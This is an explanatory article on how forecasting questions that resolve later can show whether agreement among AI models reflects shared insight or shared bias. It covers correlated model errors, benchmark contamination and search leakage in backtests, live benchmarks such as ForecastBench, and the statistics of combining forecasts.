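# Forecasting questions as unseen test items: what later outcomes reveal about agreement among AI evaluators

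## Why agreement among AI evaluators needs questions whose answers come later

Researchers and companies often ask several AI models the same question, such as which of two answers is better, whether a claim is true, or how likely an event is. People tend to trust the result more when the models agree. Forecasting questions can test whether that trust is justified because they concern events that have not happened yet. No model can have memorized the answer when it responds, and anyone can look it up later.

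In an invented example, someone asks five AI models from five companies on 1 October 2026 how likely the Democratic Party is to win a majority in the US Senate on 3 November. They answer 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77 percent, and all give the same main reason, a Democratic lead in the polls. The models may have reached the same correct conclusion through separate analyses, or they may all have relied on the same newspaper article.

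Something close to this did happen. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own election model before answering. All ten said that the Democrats would take the Senate. Without that material, six of the ten said that the Republicans would keep it. The Democrats won, as Jaime reported in *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?*, so the ten agreed and were right. But much of the credit may belong to the pollsters and the bettors. (Wheeler's was an informal test in a partisan newsletter, and it works better as an illustration than as evidence.)

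### Agreement without an answer key

Agreement among models is some evidence that an answer is correct. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers each solve a problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among twelve candidate solutions. On thirty competition mathematics problems, this method picked the right answer 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for a majority vote among repeated attempts by a single model. It works because there are many ways to get a mathematics problem wrong, so models that make mistakes usually give different answers. The method fails when the models share a misconception. On 198 graduate-level science questions, all the models gave the same wrong answer about 3 percent of the time, or on roughly six questions.

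A yes-or-no forecast gives less protection than a mathematics problem. Wrong answers to "will the Democrats win?" have nowhere to scatter to.

Models also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give a third. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among AI judges that pick the better of two responses. Three leading models from three companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their mistakes coincided so often that, by the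 paper's measure, they provided about as much statistical information as 1.4 independent judges.

All of these researchers needed an answer key to count shared mistakes. Without one, five models that are right together look the same as five models that are wrong together. Even with a key, the cause of shared mistakes can remain unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same errors in two quite different kinds of AI judge. It lists several possible reasons, including shared training, but acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish among them.

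### Answers the models already know, and answers nobody will ever know

A test with known answers is less suitable because those answers may have been in the models' training data, a problem usually called contamination.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this given only a task's ID number. The problem has since spread to models at an earlier stage of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a model into an assistant. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base,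 wrote out 96 percent of a well-known set of Python exercises with their reference solutions, though none of this text was in its input. It ranked first of the four across twenty tests, but last once the leaked items earned no credit.

Contamination is a particular problem when studying agreement. Five models that have memorized the same correct answer will agree, and they may well give explanations that look like reasoning. In one task from OpenAI's audit, hidden tests required a parameter that the task description never explicitly asked for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the comment that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of the software. OpenAI traced the comment to knowledge of the release notes, though a reader might mistake it for good engineering judgment.

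Old forecasting questions have the same weakness. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2 percent. Six of seven modern models beat a reference model whose training text ended before the answer existed, which suggests they remembered which years had gone well. Telling a model to ignore known facts is a poor remedy. The same paper cites a finding that this still leaves a 52 percent gap to true ignorance.

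At the other extreme, some items can never be settled by a later event. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes a study in which, after the 2026 elections, two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the partisan slant of ChatGPT's answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). If both judges rate an answer +1, no vote count will show whether its true slant was +1 or zero. Researchers can still compare the judges with people. Li, Yu and Li (2026) did this for 32 models in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another, on which people themselves may split 60, 30 and 10 percent over the three possible labels. Such a comparison shows how well a panel of models reproduces human opinion, but it cannot show that the panel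 was right about something people missed.

A question that resolves later avoids both problems because it has fixed rules for deciding its answer, and that answer does not yet exist when the models respond. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls asking such questions, waiting for the outcomes and then scoring the forecasts the "gold standard" for testing a forecaster. Public collections of such questions already exist, including the one described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

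Models cannot remember the answer to a question about next year, but their forecasts can still draw on what they remember, rightly or wrongly, about last year. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) identifies confident false memories of nearby facts as the main source of disagreement between model forecasts and market prices. If several models share the same false memory, they can agree on a bad forecast, and the later outcome can reveal the error.

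### The terms, with numbers

The examples below use the Senate question, with 1 for a Democratic majority and 0 for any other result.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | An AI model that someone asks for a judgement and its reasons | A model that rates an essay 7 out of 10 and explains why |
| Forecaster | An evaluator whose judgement is a probability for a future event | A model that answers "75%" to the Senate question |
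| Resolution | The moment at which events settle a question, and the answer they give it | The Democrats win the majority, so the question resolves to 1 |
| Reasoning trace | The text in which an evaluator works towards its answer; it need not show what actually produced the answer | "Start at 60%, add 15 points for the polls: 75%" |
| Brier score | The mean squared difference between forecast and outcome; lower is better | A forecast of 75% and an outcome of 1 give 0.0625 |
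| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of 100 events given 75%, about 75 happen |
| Signed error | Forecast minus outcome; the average shows whether forecasts run too high or too low | 0.75 − 1 = −0.25 |
| Shared insight | Agreement that rests on information or analysis which outcomes bear out | Five models all say 75% on 100 questions, and 76 of the events happen |
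| Shared bias | Agreement that rests on a common mistake, so that outcomes depart from the forecast in a systematic way | Five models all say 75% on 100 questions, and 55 of the events happen |

The Brier score goes back to a 1950 article by G. W. Brier in *Monthly Weather Review*. For N questions, with forecast p and outcome o on each, it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

One model gave the Democrats a 75 percent chance of winning, and they won, so p = 0.75 and o = 1. The difference is −0.25, and its square, the model's score, is 0.0625. If the Democrats had lost, the difference would have been 0.75 and the score 0.5625. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline to beat.

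If that model answers 75 percent on each of 100 questions and 75 of the events happen, its average squared error is (75 × 0.0625 + 25 × 0.5625) / 100 = 0.1875. If only 55 happen, the error is 0.2875, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50 percent every time. In that second case, the average signed error is 0.75 − 0.55 = +0.20, meaning the forecasts were 20 percentage points too high on average. If all five models answered this way, asking all five instead of one would have increased confidence without improving accuracy.

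A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 75 of the 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 75 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. So is a second forecaster who gives 80 events a 90 percent chance and the other 20 a 15 percent chance, if 72 of the 80 and 3 of the 20 happen. But the second forecaster also separates likely events from unlikely ones, so it has a better Brier score, 0.0975 compared with 0.1875.

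### From question to score

A procedure for putting agreement to the test has five steps.

1. Fix the question and its rules. Write down what counts as "yes", which source decides, and by when. For the Senate question, do independents who sit with the Democrats count towards a majority? If nobody settles that beforehand, whoever does the scoring can choose the reading that flatters the models.

2. Record every forecast with its reasons, its sources and a time stamp. The stamp guards against forecasts that someone made or touched up after the event. Copies of the sources matter as well, because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, web pages can change while their publication date stays the same.

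3. Compare the reasoning while the answer is still unknown. Do all five traces lean on one poll? Does any of them consider that the polls could all be off in the same direction? This step guards against hindsight. A reader who knows that the Democrats won will find the arguments for a Democratic win rather wise.

4. Wait until every question has run its course. "Will this happen by December?" can turn into a yes in October, but it can become a no only when December is over. Anyone who tallies the results early will count too many yeses.

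5. Score every recorded forecast under the rules from the first step, including the dull ones and the embarrassing ones. This guards against a record made up of hits.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models search the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches and give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. After each match, the models received the final score and reviewed their forecasts. In a separate project at LMU Munich, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked Spain to win the tournament, while Mistral Large picked France. Stefan Feuerriegel, who leads the project, thinks such differences can give clues to what information the models use. Agreement gives fewer such clues, so it is useful to save the models' reasons and sources along with their forecasts.

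### One outcome proves very little

A single outcome can't show that a probability was right or wrong unless the forecaster said 0 or 100 percent. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the chances that human forecasters and betting markets gave the Democrats in the Senate: 82 percent at Silver Bulletin, 79 at his own FiftyPlusOne, 76 at Polymarket, 75.5 at Kalshi, and 50 at *The Economist*. After the Democratic win, Silver Bulletin's Brier score on this question is 0.032, better than *The Economist*'s 0.25. But if the real chance was 60 percent, *The Economist*'s forecast was closer to it and would still have scored worse than Silver Bulletin's six times out of ten.

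The five models in the invented case are in the same position. A Democratic win had a 75 percent chance if their forecast was sound, and a chance of, say, 55 percent if they shared a bias. The win is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the forecast was sound as if it was biased, which is weak evidence that it was sound. Telling shared insight from shared bias takes a statistical test over many questions.

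The questions also have to be about different things. Jaime gives Polymarket's odds for eight settled Senate races. The Democrats' chances averaged about 63 percent, so one would expect roughly five wins, and they won all eight. The races took place on one night, and a single national swing could have tipped several of them together, so they count for far fewer than eight independent tests. The average signed error of −0.37 is therefore weaker evidence of a bias against the Democrats than its size suggests. A forecaster who guessed the direction of the swing and predicted every race accordingly, with near certainty, would have scored very well. One lucky guess would help much less on eight questions about football, interest rates, court rulings and elections in different countries.

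## Live benchmarks as a supply of unseen items, and how answers still leak

Ruling out luck takes hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects. Several organisations now write such questions, collect forecasts and look up the answers all year round. Researchers call these collections live benchmarks because new questions keep coming in and old ones drop out once their outcomes are known.

### How ForecastBench works

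The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues designed to need almost no human labour. Every day at midnight UTC, a program gathers new questions from nine sources, checks whether any old ones have resolved, and removes low-quality questions.

Four of the sources are sites where people bet on or predict events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The program copies their questions, favouring those with a lot of trading. Karger and colleagues call these copied questions market questions.

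The other five sources are databases. ACLED counts protests and armed clashes around the world, FRED holds economic statistics, and Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and DBnomics supply share prices and other figures that change over time. The program creates "dataset questions" from these sources by filling in templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent by a certain date. Half of the 6,435 questions in the original bank came from ACLED, so the organisers draw equal numbers from each source.

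A new question set comes out every second Sunday. AI teams get it 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves them little time to answer by hand or to game the test. The original sets had 1,000 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that by August 2026 a round had 500, half market questions and half dataset questions.

A market question requires one forecast, while a dataset question requires eight, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The question about protests in Niger will therefore have its first answer in a week and its last in a decade. As with the Senate races, a single event, such as a coup, could make several of the eight forecasts wrong at once.

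Half of each original set consisted of combination questions, each of which pairs two ordinary questions. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance to a record high on the US stock market and a 30 percent chance to a recession. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 15 percent. But they rarely happen together, so a sensible forecast might be 5 percent. Two models that agree on each event separately can still disagree about the pair.

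Until a market question is settled, the organisers score each forecast against the site's crowd forecast from the day before. This gives an early indication of accuracy, but it is the wrong measure for finding shared bias, because models that make the same mistake as the crowd score well. The organisers also fill in missing forecasts, using the crowd's figure for market questions and 50 percent for dataset questions. Researchers who reuse the data have to remove the filled-in forecasts before measuring agreement, because otherwise two models that both failed to answer will seem to agree perfectly.

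New models enter the main ranking after 50 days, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that it needs about that much data for a reliable estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). A preliminary ranking, which uses only dataset questions and comes out after about ten days, can mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the human experts there in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had been settled.

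### Other live benchmarks

Metaculus (2026) runs its own benchmark, FutureEval, on questions that its staff release one at a time. Each question stays open to bots for an hour and a half. Human professionals answer some of the same questions in private so that bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, some of which asked for a number or a choice among several options.

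Metaculus ran 65 of those bots itself, mostly to compare language models under one standard prompt. That makes FutureEval useful for studying agreement, but the prompt includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. If all 65 bots lean towards predicting no change, that advice may be the reason.

FutureX and Prophet Arena are also live. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), FutureX lets AI agents research freely but does not measure calibration, whereas Prophet Arena measures it. FutureX is therefore less useful for finding out whether models that agree are also overconfident.

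### How good the forecasts are

The first ForecastBench results, from 2024, are now out of date. In them, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, clearly beat every model, and the best models did only about as well as the general public.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also passed this test, but by smaller margins. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

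The superforecasters had not made a new forecast for the benchmark since July 2024, so the two sides had answered different questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Dominus's reconstruction shows how this works for market questions.

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have been settled, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Over the whole pool of market questions, the market's average score was 0.0769. The adjustment credits the superforecasters with the same advantage on that pool, which gives 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596. The last step converts this to the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent earns 50:

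Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score) = 100 × (1 − √0.0596) ≈ 75.6

Cassi's figure on 11 August was 76.6. The calculation assumes that the superforecasters would have kept their advantage over the market on two years of questions they never saw. Their index can also change without new forecasts from them. It fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 by August because the pool had come to include questions that were harder for the market to predict.

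The one-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Cassi beat the market by 0.022, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters' interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the two largely overlap. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected within days in *Not So Fast* (2026). It has a commercial reason to object, since a superforecaster team can charge more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, according to Hindustan Times. But its arguments do not depend on that motive. *Not So Fast* says that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are what make them good. It also says that some "market" questions,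 such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, look more like exercises in sports statistics than the unfamiliar problems Good Judgment's clients bring.

The institute had already listed the age of the human data as a caveat, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that a round run like the last one would only "reset the clock on the fundamental flaw". Until new human forecasts are available, the comparison uses those from 2024.

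More recent evidence on teamwork comes from Metaculus's spring tournament, where ten professional forecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts. Together they beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, which on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between giving the eventual outcome 71 percent and giving it 70. The lead was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 it had been 20 points, or about 70 percent against 57. Good Judgment's remark that professionals lead the bots on Metaculus "by a large margin" therefore fits the earlier rounds much better than this one. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

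On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest open to humans and machines. Hindustan Times reported that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude to whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants scored highest by staying close to the right answer for longest, which may favour a bot that can check the news every hour. The human entrants also may not have been the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI companies that compete in these tournaments, called recent results "more like exhibition results" than strict contests.

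For standard questions over a few months, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. This makes their agreement harder to interpret. Two excellent forecasters will give similar answers because both are near the best available estimate, so similar answers alone no longer suggest that one copied the other or that both made the same mistake.

### Asking about events that have already happened

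Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers ask models about past events as if they had not happened yet. This is called backtesting. It gives results the same day, but it works only if the models do not know what happened.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much difference such knowledge can make. He asked 15 models, without internet access, for a probability on each of 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold that had resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Ten were large commercial models that run in the cloud, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and five were small enough to run on a local computer. The newest models had training data up to August 2025, so Douven counted a question as clean only if it had resolved after 1 September 2025. Of his first 208 questions, 48 were clean, and he added 46 more to make a clean set of 94.

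| Average forecast of | Brier score, first 208 questions | Brier score, 94 clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five local models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| Gap (local models' extra error) | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The gap between the cloud and local models shrank by three quarters, almost entirely because the cloud models did worse. The local models, whose training mostly ended too early for them to have seen many outcomes, scored about the same on both sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent for 70 percent of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but for only 44 percent of the later ones.

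To check whether the 46 added questions differed in kind, Douven repeated the comparison on only the 48 clean questions from the first batch, and the gap still fell, to 13.4 percent. Neither group could forecast well from memory. On the clean questions, the plain average of either group did worse than answering 50 percent every time, though a weighted combination of the models did slightly better than the constant 50 percent.

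The ranking of individual models changed too. The correlation between the ranks on the two sets was 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this change is probably noise, since Douven considers 94 questions too few for a stable ranking, so the collapse of the gap is the firmer result.

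In a study of agreement, a question counts as unseen only if it resolved after every model's training data ended, so adding one recent model can rule out a question for the whole panel. Even then, a model may have seen the answer. Karger and colleagues point out that published cutoff dates are estimates and that later stages of training can add newer facts.

### How a search engine gives away the answer

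Good forecasters read the news, so a realistic backtest has to let models search. The usual precaution is to restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term "feature leakage" for later information that gets into what a model reads at test time, as distinct from outcomes that were already in its training data.

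Suppose a researcher in December 2026 asks a model to forecast the Senate election as if it were 1 October. The model searches for pages dated September or earlier, and several things can go wrong.

- An article from September still has its old address and date, but an editor has since added a paragraph about the result.
- The article itself is unchanged, but a list of recommended stories beside it has the headline "What the new Democratic majority means for taxes".
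- The search engine shows a short summary with each link, which it wrote in December.
- A profile of an obscure candidate comes up first, because she won and thousands of people have since looked for her. The page contains nothing from after the election, and its position gives the answer away.

The choice of questions can also leak answers. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can't be settled as no until the deadline, so if it was already settled in 2026, the answer must be yes. A model can use this pattern to answer correctly without any information about the subject.

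A few leaked answers can be enough to make a model appear to beat human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about how well AI forecasts, covers a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The reviewers distrust the result, partly because Google may have given the model articles with the wrong dates, and partly because the model's score includes a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd's. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd. Even if the corrected score is accepted, four leaked answers on questions of average difficulty would account for the model's entire lead.

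Wang and colleagues built FABench to close these gaps while still allowing immediate scoring. It is a replay benchmark, in which a model researches 287 questions using only information that was public by a fixed past date, 1 July 2026. One question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6 percent, the first estimate for the previous quarter. A fixed rule sets such thresholds from earlier data, so nobody can choose them with the outcome in mind.

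Half of each list of search results comes from an archive of about 20 million news pages that a crawler saved before 1 July, so these pages cannot have changed since. The other half comes from the live web, where a second AI model first processes each page. It removes the recommended stories and withholds the page if anything on it dates from after 1 July, or if it cannot determine whether anything does. The forecasting model never receives the search engine's summaries.

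This reviewer is given neither the question nor the answer. A reviewer given the answer would be better at spotting it, but might also remove legitimate forecasts. Wang and colleagues describe a rival system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter is given the answer. It withheld a legitimate prediction about an award, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the result. Such a filter removes the forecasts that proved right and leaves the ones that proved wrong, so every model in a panel would see evidence skewed in the same direction.

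FABench's AI reviewer withheld 16 percent of some 300,000 pages. The researchers had about 3,000 pages reviewed again with more computing effort, and found 14 that should not have got through. At that rate, a model that reads 50 screened pages has about a one in five chance of seeing later information, though most of it will have nothing to do with the question. The true rate may be higher, because both reviews used the same instructions and may miss the same kinds of leak, even when they agree that a page is safe.

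No filter can remove what a model remembers from training. Without any search, the best model on FABench reached a Brier Index of 55, only five points above the score for always answering 50 percent. Widespread memorization is therefore unlikely, though a few remembered answers would not show up in such an average. Wang and colleagues also disclose that some of the questions came from writers who could already see the outcomes.

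### Unresolved is not the same as novel

Live questions rule out all of this because there is no answer to leak, but they can still be easy. For example, nobody knows on 1 October whether a government with a large majority will fall before Christmas, though almost anyone can guess that it probably won't.

Live benchmarks contain many questions with predictable answers. Dominus found that on half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders considered the outcome nearly certain. On FutureEval, two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no. A forecaster who knew only that fact and gave every question a 33 percent chance of yes would have a Brier score of about 0.22, better than the baseline of 0.25.

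Dataset questions have a related weakness. Their templates and sources have been public since 2024, and Good Judgment argues that developers can now train for them. A model can learn how often the monthly number of protests in Niger jumps by 10 percent, even though no developer can train it on next month's number. Five models that have learned this rate from the same database will give nearly the same forecast.

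Easy questions can also hide a shared bias. The five models that said 75 percent on 100 questions, of which only 55 came true, had a Brier score of 0.2875. If the test adds 100 easy questions on which all five say 3 percent and three events happen, they score 0.029 on those and average 0.158 over all 200, which looks like respectable forecasting by a panel in close agreement. The average signed error drops from 20 percentage points to 10, even though the models' forecasts on the original questions are still 20 points too high.

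A question is novel here to the extent that past patterns do not decide it. Researchers can estimate this in advance by working out what someone would forecast from historical frequencies alone. If the models all give that forecast, their agreement shows that they have learned the pattern, and the outcome will mostly test whether the pattern held.

Forecasters usually start from the historical rate and adjust a little. This has worked well on most subjects, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes how the best humans and the best AI systems have been too cautious about progress in AI year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts see no flaw in the method. They argue that unlikely things do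 happen, and that because advances in AI tend to come together, the missed forecasts amount to one large mistake.

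## The statistics of what outcomes can say about agreement

How much confidence two agreeing forecasters deserve depends on whether they saw the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show this with two coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it comes up heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is 2/3, and two sensible forecasters who saw the flip will both say so. If each forecaster instead saw a different flip of that coin, and both flips came up heads, each would still say 2/3, but the chance given both flips is 4/5.

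The two forecasts are the same in either case. Over many such draws, though, the coin will be two-headed either 67 or 80 percent of the time, depending on what the forecasters knew, so we can use the outcomes to tell the two cases apart.

### Two forecasts of 70 percent

Suppose two calibrated models forecast many events, and each would have given every event a 50 percent probability before seeing any evidence. For some of these events, both models end up at 70 percent. How often should those events happen?

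The calculation is easier in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent means odds of 1, and a forecast of 70 percent means odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, so each model's evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both factors apply:

2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a chance of 5.44/6.44 ≈ 84 percent

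If both models had the same evidence, the second forecast adds nothing, and 70 percent of the events should happen.

| Events that happen when both models say 70% | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| 84% | Separate evidence, used well |
| Between 70% and 84% | Partly shared evidence, used well |
| 70% | The same evidence, used well |
| Below 70% | Shared overconfidence |

The range widens with more models. If five models each assign a probability of 75 percent based on separate evidence, the combined odds are 3 to the fifth power, or 243 to 1, and the event is 99.6 percent likely. If five models all assign 75 percent on 100 questions and 76 of the events happen, the forecasts are well calibrated, but the other four models have added almost no information to the first.

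These readings depend on the starting probability of 50 percent. For any other starting probability, the combined odds are the product of the two models' odds divided by the starting odds. On FutureEval, where about a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved to yes, two forecasts of 70 percent from separate evidence would imply 92 percent. If the starting probability is 90 percent, a forecast of 70 percent reflects evidence against the event. Two such forecasts from separate evidence lower the probability to 38 percent, so it would not be a sign of overconfidence if these events happened far less than 70 percent of the time.

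A frequency of exactly 70 percent is also ambiguous unless each model is calibrated on its own. If two models use separate evidence but are overconfident, so that their 70 percent forecasts come true only 60 percent of the time, about 70 percent of the events to which both models gave 70 percent would still happen. To rule this out, a researcher has to check all of each model's 70 percent forecasts, including those on which the other model disagreed.

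Independence is also a strong condition. One model's evidence must not help predict the other's, either among events that happen or among events that don't. Two models that read different newspapers fail this condition if both newspapers rewrote the same press release.

Few forecasts are exactly 70 percent, so it makes sense to use all the forecasts. A logistic regression can estimate the factor by which the models' average forecast, measured in log odds from the starting point, must be multiplied to match the outcomes. For two models, a factor of 2 corresponds to the 84 percent case and a factor of 1 to the 70 percent case. A factor below 1 means the forecasts were too far from the starting point.

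### Forecasters who see part of the picture

The coin example illustrates what Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar call the partial information framework, in which forecasters disagree because they use different parts of the available information. Each forecaster gives the correct probability given the part it uses.

In the numerical version, a pool holds many small pieces of good and bad news about an event, which happens if the good outweighs the bad. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces. Suppose two forecasters each see a fifth of the pool and both say 70 percent. By the model's formulas, the best combined forecast is 89 percent if their fifths have nothing in common, 77 percent if they share half of what they saw, and 70 percent if they saw the same fifth. (The first figure is higher than 84 because the pieces of news are independent outright, whereas the odds calculation only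 needs evidence that is independent once the outcome is given.)

The average of the two forecasts is 70 percent in all three cases, which is too cautious in two of them. Forecasting researchers therefore often push an average away from 50 percent, which they call extremizing. Satopää and colleagues prove that, unless all forecasters use the same information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. The push should be larger when the forecasters' information overlaps less. Five AI models that ran the same search and read the same ten articles may have nearly the same information, in which case extremizing their average would produce an overconfident forecast.

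Even when forecasters are calibrated and their observations are independent, their forecasts don't determine the best combined forecast. The same paper proves this with an example, which can be made numerical. Suppose four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely. One forecaster learns only whether the situation is in {A, B}, and the other learns only whether it is in {A, C}.

| | Chance in A | Chance in B | Chance in C | Chance in D |
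|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Second version | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In both versions, each forecaster says 70 percent half the time and 30 percent otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated. Situation A is the only one in which both say 70 percent, and the event then happens 80 percent of the time in the first version and every time in the second. So 84 percent is a useful benchmark for separate evidence, but a result of 80 or 90 percent would also be consistent with it.

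*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) shows how to measure information overlap before any outcome is known. A calibrated forecaster with no information gives the base rate every time, and one with complete information gives only 0 or 100 percent. The more information a calibrated forecaster has, the more its forecasts vary, so their variance measures its information. The covariance of two forecasters' forecasts, or how much the forecasts rise and fall together, measures the information the forecasters share.

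In this framework, a forecaster's information includes what they choose to notice. In one of the paper's data sets, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from the same photographs, but they could pay attention to different things in them. On these guesses and on a set of political forecasts, the framework produced better combined estimates than methods that treat disagreement as measurement error. Two AI models given identical documents may likewise use different parts of them.

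The weak point is the assumption that the models are calibrated. If two models learned the same false information, their forecasts will also rise and fall together, and before the outcomes are known, their covariance looks the same as if they shared knowledge. Outcomes provide a check because a calibrated forecaster's covariance with the outcomes equals the variance of its forecasts. For example, a model that forecasts 70 percent on half its questions and 30 percent on the rest has a forecast variance of 0.04. If the events happen 70 and 30 percent of the time, the covariance is also 0.04. If they happen 60 and 40 percent of the time, the covariance is 0.02, so half of the variance in the forecasts was unrelated to the outcomes.

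### Bias, information and noise

This comparison of variance and covariance is also the core of the BIN model. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) introduced the model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to explain why some forecasters do better than others. In their opening example, which also uses coins, someone flips a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the chance of two heads.

- With no information, the right forecast is 25 percent.
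- A forecaster who sees the first flip says 0 or 50 percent. The forecasts vary, but the variation follows the outcome, so it reflects information.
- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and who sees the first flip, says 0 or 60 percent. The average is 30 percent instead of 25, which is bias.
- A forecaster who sees an unrelated flip, and mistakes it for the first, also says 0 or 50 percent. The average is right, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome. This is noise.

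For real questions, the model assumes a hidden score Z* that decides the event, which happens if the score is above zero. The forecaster has an impression Z of this score, and the three components are

Bias = average of Z − average of Z*

Information = covariance of Z and Z*

Noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The model then converts the impression into a probability. It assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them and leave nothing to measure. It also assumes that the scores are normally distributed, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that questions are independent.

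Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. Untrained individuals had a bias of 0.46 towards predicting change. A forecaster with that bias, but no information or noise, would give a 33 percent chance to events that happen 19 percent of the time. Training, teamwork and the selection of top performers each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to remove biases.

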